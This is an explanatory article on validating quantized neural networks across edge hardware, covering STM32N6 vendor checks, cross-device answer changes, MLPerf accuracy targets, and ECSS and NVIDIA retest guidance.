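The STM32N6 is a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics that combines a small processor, memory and an accelerator for 8-bit networks on one chip. The company's *How to validate a neural network on STM32N6* describes three stages of testing. First, a PC program checks whether the network fits in memory and which operations the accelerator supports. Unsupported operations run on the ordinary processor, usually 10 to 100 times slower. Next, the tools load a test program onto the board, send it inputs over a cable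 and compare its outputs with those of the source model file. Finally, the developer tests the complete application.

For many STMicroelectronics chips, developers can also run a version of the converted network on a PC. The company's *How to Validate a Neural Network on STM32* recommends this because it separates conversion bugs from hardware problems. The N6 compiler, however, produces code that runs only on the accelerator, so developers have to compare outputs on the board.

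STMicroelectronics explains that the comparison uses the developer's quantized file as its reference, not the original network. If quantization made that file inaccurate, the device can reproduce its errors and still pass. The developer therefore needs to measure the quantized file's accuracy before importing it, and also needs labelled data for the test on the board. Without labels, the tool's "accuracy" is only the rate of agreement between device and file, so a network that is right 10 percent of the time can score 100 percent. If the developer supplies no data, the tool uses random inputs, which can reveal crashes but not accuracy on real images.

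The company also sets a target of at least 0.99 for cosine similarity,

Σ *r*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / √(Σ *r*ᵢ² × Σ *d*ᵢ²)

where *r*ᵢ are the file's outputs and *d*ᵢ the device's. It advises developers to investigate values of 0.95 or below. Suppose the file gives three classes scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 0, and the device gives 4.9, 5.0 and 0. The similarity is 49 / 49.01, or 0.9998, although the answer has changed. A device that halved every score would get a perfect 1. The measure is good for finding a broken layer, but the developer has to count changed decisions separately. If the similarity is too low, the developer can compile smaller and smaller parts of the network until the faulty one is found.

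The board's report includes the time per input, the memory traffic and the division of work between accelerator and processor. It does not include measurements of the stack and heap, the working memory a program uses as it runs. The finished product may also use different clock and cache settings from the test program, so the developer should repeat the timing and memory tests with the real application.

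### One file on two machines

A compiled model can pass the vendor's checks and still give different answers from the version on a developer's computer. Michelson and colleagues ran two language models on a Mac and on the RB3 board, using the same 4-bit file and prompts on both. The test had 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, but one question was too long to run.

| Model | Accuracy on Mac | Accuracy on board | Answers changed | Right only on Mac | Right only on board |
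|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.10% | 41.05% | 56 | 13 | 12 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.30% | 68.30% | 224 | 79 | 59 |

The one-point drop for LFM2 could be due to chance, but the changes in individual answers were not random. For each model, the team reran 20 of the questions whose answers had changed, three times on each machine, and every disagreement reappeared. The two machines had different software libraries as well as different chips, so the experiment does not show which caused the changes.

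A third model, H2O Lightning 4B, gave the same answer on both machines for 97 of 100 questions. But on 32 questions, at least one probability differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. The model had passed the publisher's check, which allows differences of up to 0.05. A drone programmed to act only when a probability exceeds 0.5 could therefore act on one machine but not on the other.

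Running time and memory were no easier to predict from the Mac. The two language models took about 12 times as long on the board as on the Mac, and H2O took 17 times as long. The board had about 5.25 GiB of memory, but its software limited each GPU allocation to 256 MiB. H2O's table of word representations needed 497 MiB, so it had to stay on the CPU.

Sometimes the device does not run the software that the developer requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra configured ONNX Runtime to use the XNNPACK kernels on a Raspberry Pi. The runtime reported no error but used its default kernels instead. They discovered this from the records of individual runs and discarded the comparison.

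The loss from quantization can depend on the chip too. In an older table, OpenVINO's *Model Accuracy and Performance for INT8 and FP32*, an 8-bit version of the language model BERT lost 0.11 points on one Intel processor, 0.34 on another and 0.46 on an integrated GPU. ResNet-50 lost 0.09 on all three, so a developer who tested only ResNet-50 would not have noticed that the loss can vary by chip.

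### Cameras, image files and arithmetic

Different devices may also give the model different inputs. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen in a dark room. One version of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, then labelled all the photographs. Accuracy was between 59 and 64 percent for every phone, but for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, the label was right for at least one phone's photograph and wrong for another's.

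The team then varied one cause at a time.

| What differed | Pictures with both right and wrong labels |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression quality | 7.6% |
| Image file format | 9.7% |
| Software that turned raw sensor data into a picture | 14.1% |
| Phone running the model on identical image files | 0.64% |

The last row is the test of processors and operating systems, which used a different set of five phones. That 0.64 percent apparently came from JPEG decoding rather than the network's arithmetic. Two of the phones decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels, and the differences disappeared when the team used PNG files instead.

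This result shows that a developer who copies one set of image files to every device will miss most of the variation that users of a camera app see. It is historical evidence about one classifier, though, and does not show that arithmetic is harmless on every device. In 2026, LFM2's answers changed on 11 percent of questions when both machines received identical text. In a test with an iPhone and a Samsung phone, Cidon and colleagues reduced the instability from 7.2 to 4.2 percent by further training on data that included ten iPhone photographs per class. This training changes the weights, so it produces a new model that needs its own evaluation.

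### What the MLPerf accuracy rule allows

MLPerf Inference is a set of industry benchmarks for how fast computers run trained models. Its organizer, MLCommons, sets minimum accuracy scores so that companies cannot gain speed by sacrificing too much accuracy. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the targets for edge devices. In the Closed division, companies must use the reference model, while the Open division also allows retraining or a different model. For ResNet-50, the target is 99 percent of the FP32 accuracy of 76.46 percent:

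0.99 × 76.46% = 75.70%

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard test for this classifier, a submission could get 382 fewer right than the reference and still pass. The rule limits the net loss but not the number of changed answers. A copy like Rane's 8-bit ResNet-50, which lost 0.15 points, would pass easily, even though a flip rate of 4.07 percent would change about 2,000 labels.

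An average can also hide one very bad result. In a benchmark for outlining organs in medical scans, the reference model's mean overlap score is 0.8633, and the two targets are 99 and 99.9 percent of that. With 42 scans, one scan's score could fall by 0.36 under the 99 percent target, or by 0.036 under the 99.9 percent target, if the others stayed the same.

The required share depends on the task. For the object detector YOLO11, MLCommons (2026) set a default target of 95 percent for submissions that favour speed, and a 99 percent target for "mission-critical applications". For summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons also requires the total length to exceed 90 percent of the reference's, so a system can't save time by writing much less. AIwire (2025) reported that systems using 4-bit floating-point numbers met the accuracy targets. These targets cover average scores on the benchmarks, so a device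 maker still has to check individual decisions on its own task.

### Guidance for spacecraft and road vehicles

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes European space standards, gives more direct advice on testing an optimized model. It covers all but the most critical category of software. After pruning, quantization or layer merging, it suggests repeating all the model tests, including the evaluation on the test data. If engineers run these tests on a development computer, they can test the model again on the final hardware. The handbook uses "can" rather than "shall", so these are recommendations, and each project sets its own requirements.

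The handbook includes the second round because running time and power consumption depend on the hardware. Michelson and colleagues' results give a stronger reason, because the answers changed as well. If an optimized model does badly, ECSS recommends another optimization method, quantization-aware training, or a return to model development. It also mentions tools that search for inputs on which a model and its quantized copy give different answers, which could find changes that a fixed test set misses.

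On spacecraft, radiation can also flip bits in memory and alter the weights after approval. ECSS suggests flipping bits deliberately during testing to see how performance changes.

For road vehicles, NVIDIA supplies a safety version of the TensorRT runtime and a "proxy" version for development computers. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its DRIVE OS vehicle software, the proxy is part of the development process but is not certified. Tests with the proxy can find faults early, but they do not replace tests with the safety runtime on the vehicle's computer. NVIDIA also states that DRIVE OS does not support building one engine for several GPU architectures, so a manufacturer that uses two architectures needs two engines.

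### Records and retests

A developer can justify a partial retest only if they know what has stayed the same, so they should record hashes of the quantized and compiled files, the calibration images, the compiler and driver versions, the build settings, the chip's model and revision, and the kernels that actually ran. Vendors' automatic checks cover part of this. STMicroelectronics' *Validation and Performance Measurement* describes a signature check on the board that covers memory sizes, the number of operations and the tool versions. Two networks with the same layers but different weights could match on all of those, so the hashes are still needed.

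ECSS recommends full retests after optimization. For several other changes, vendors explain what may differ but do not prescribe a retest, so the developer has to infer that one is needed.

| Change | Retest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, merging layers or quantizing again, even if only the calibration data are new | Full | Advice from ECSS; Rane found changed decisions between calibration sets |
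| First use on the final hardware, or a move to a new chip architecture | Full, with time, memory and power | Advice from ECSS on target hardware |
| Engine rebuilt from the same file, or with a new TensorRT version | Partial: close decisions, time and memory; full if decisions change | Inferred from NVIDIA's warning that rebuilt engines differ |
| Same engine on another GPU of the same architecture | Partial: sample outputs, time and memory | Inferred from NVIDIA's compatibility checks |
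| New camera, image format or image-processing software | Full test of the application with new images | Inferred from the phone tests by Cidon and colleagues |

A retest on one new board may not cover devices already in use. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites evidence that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years where reliability matters, so a manufacturer may have several generations of boards in the field. Before sending an update to all of them, the manufacturer needs to test each combination of chip, driver and compiled file that will be in use.
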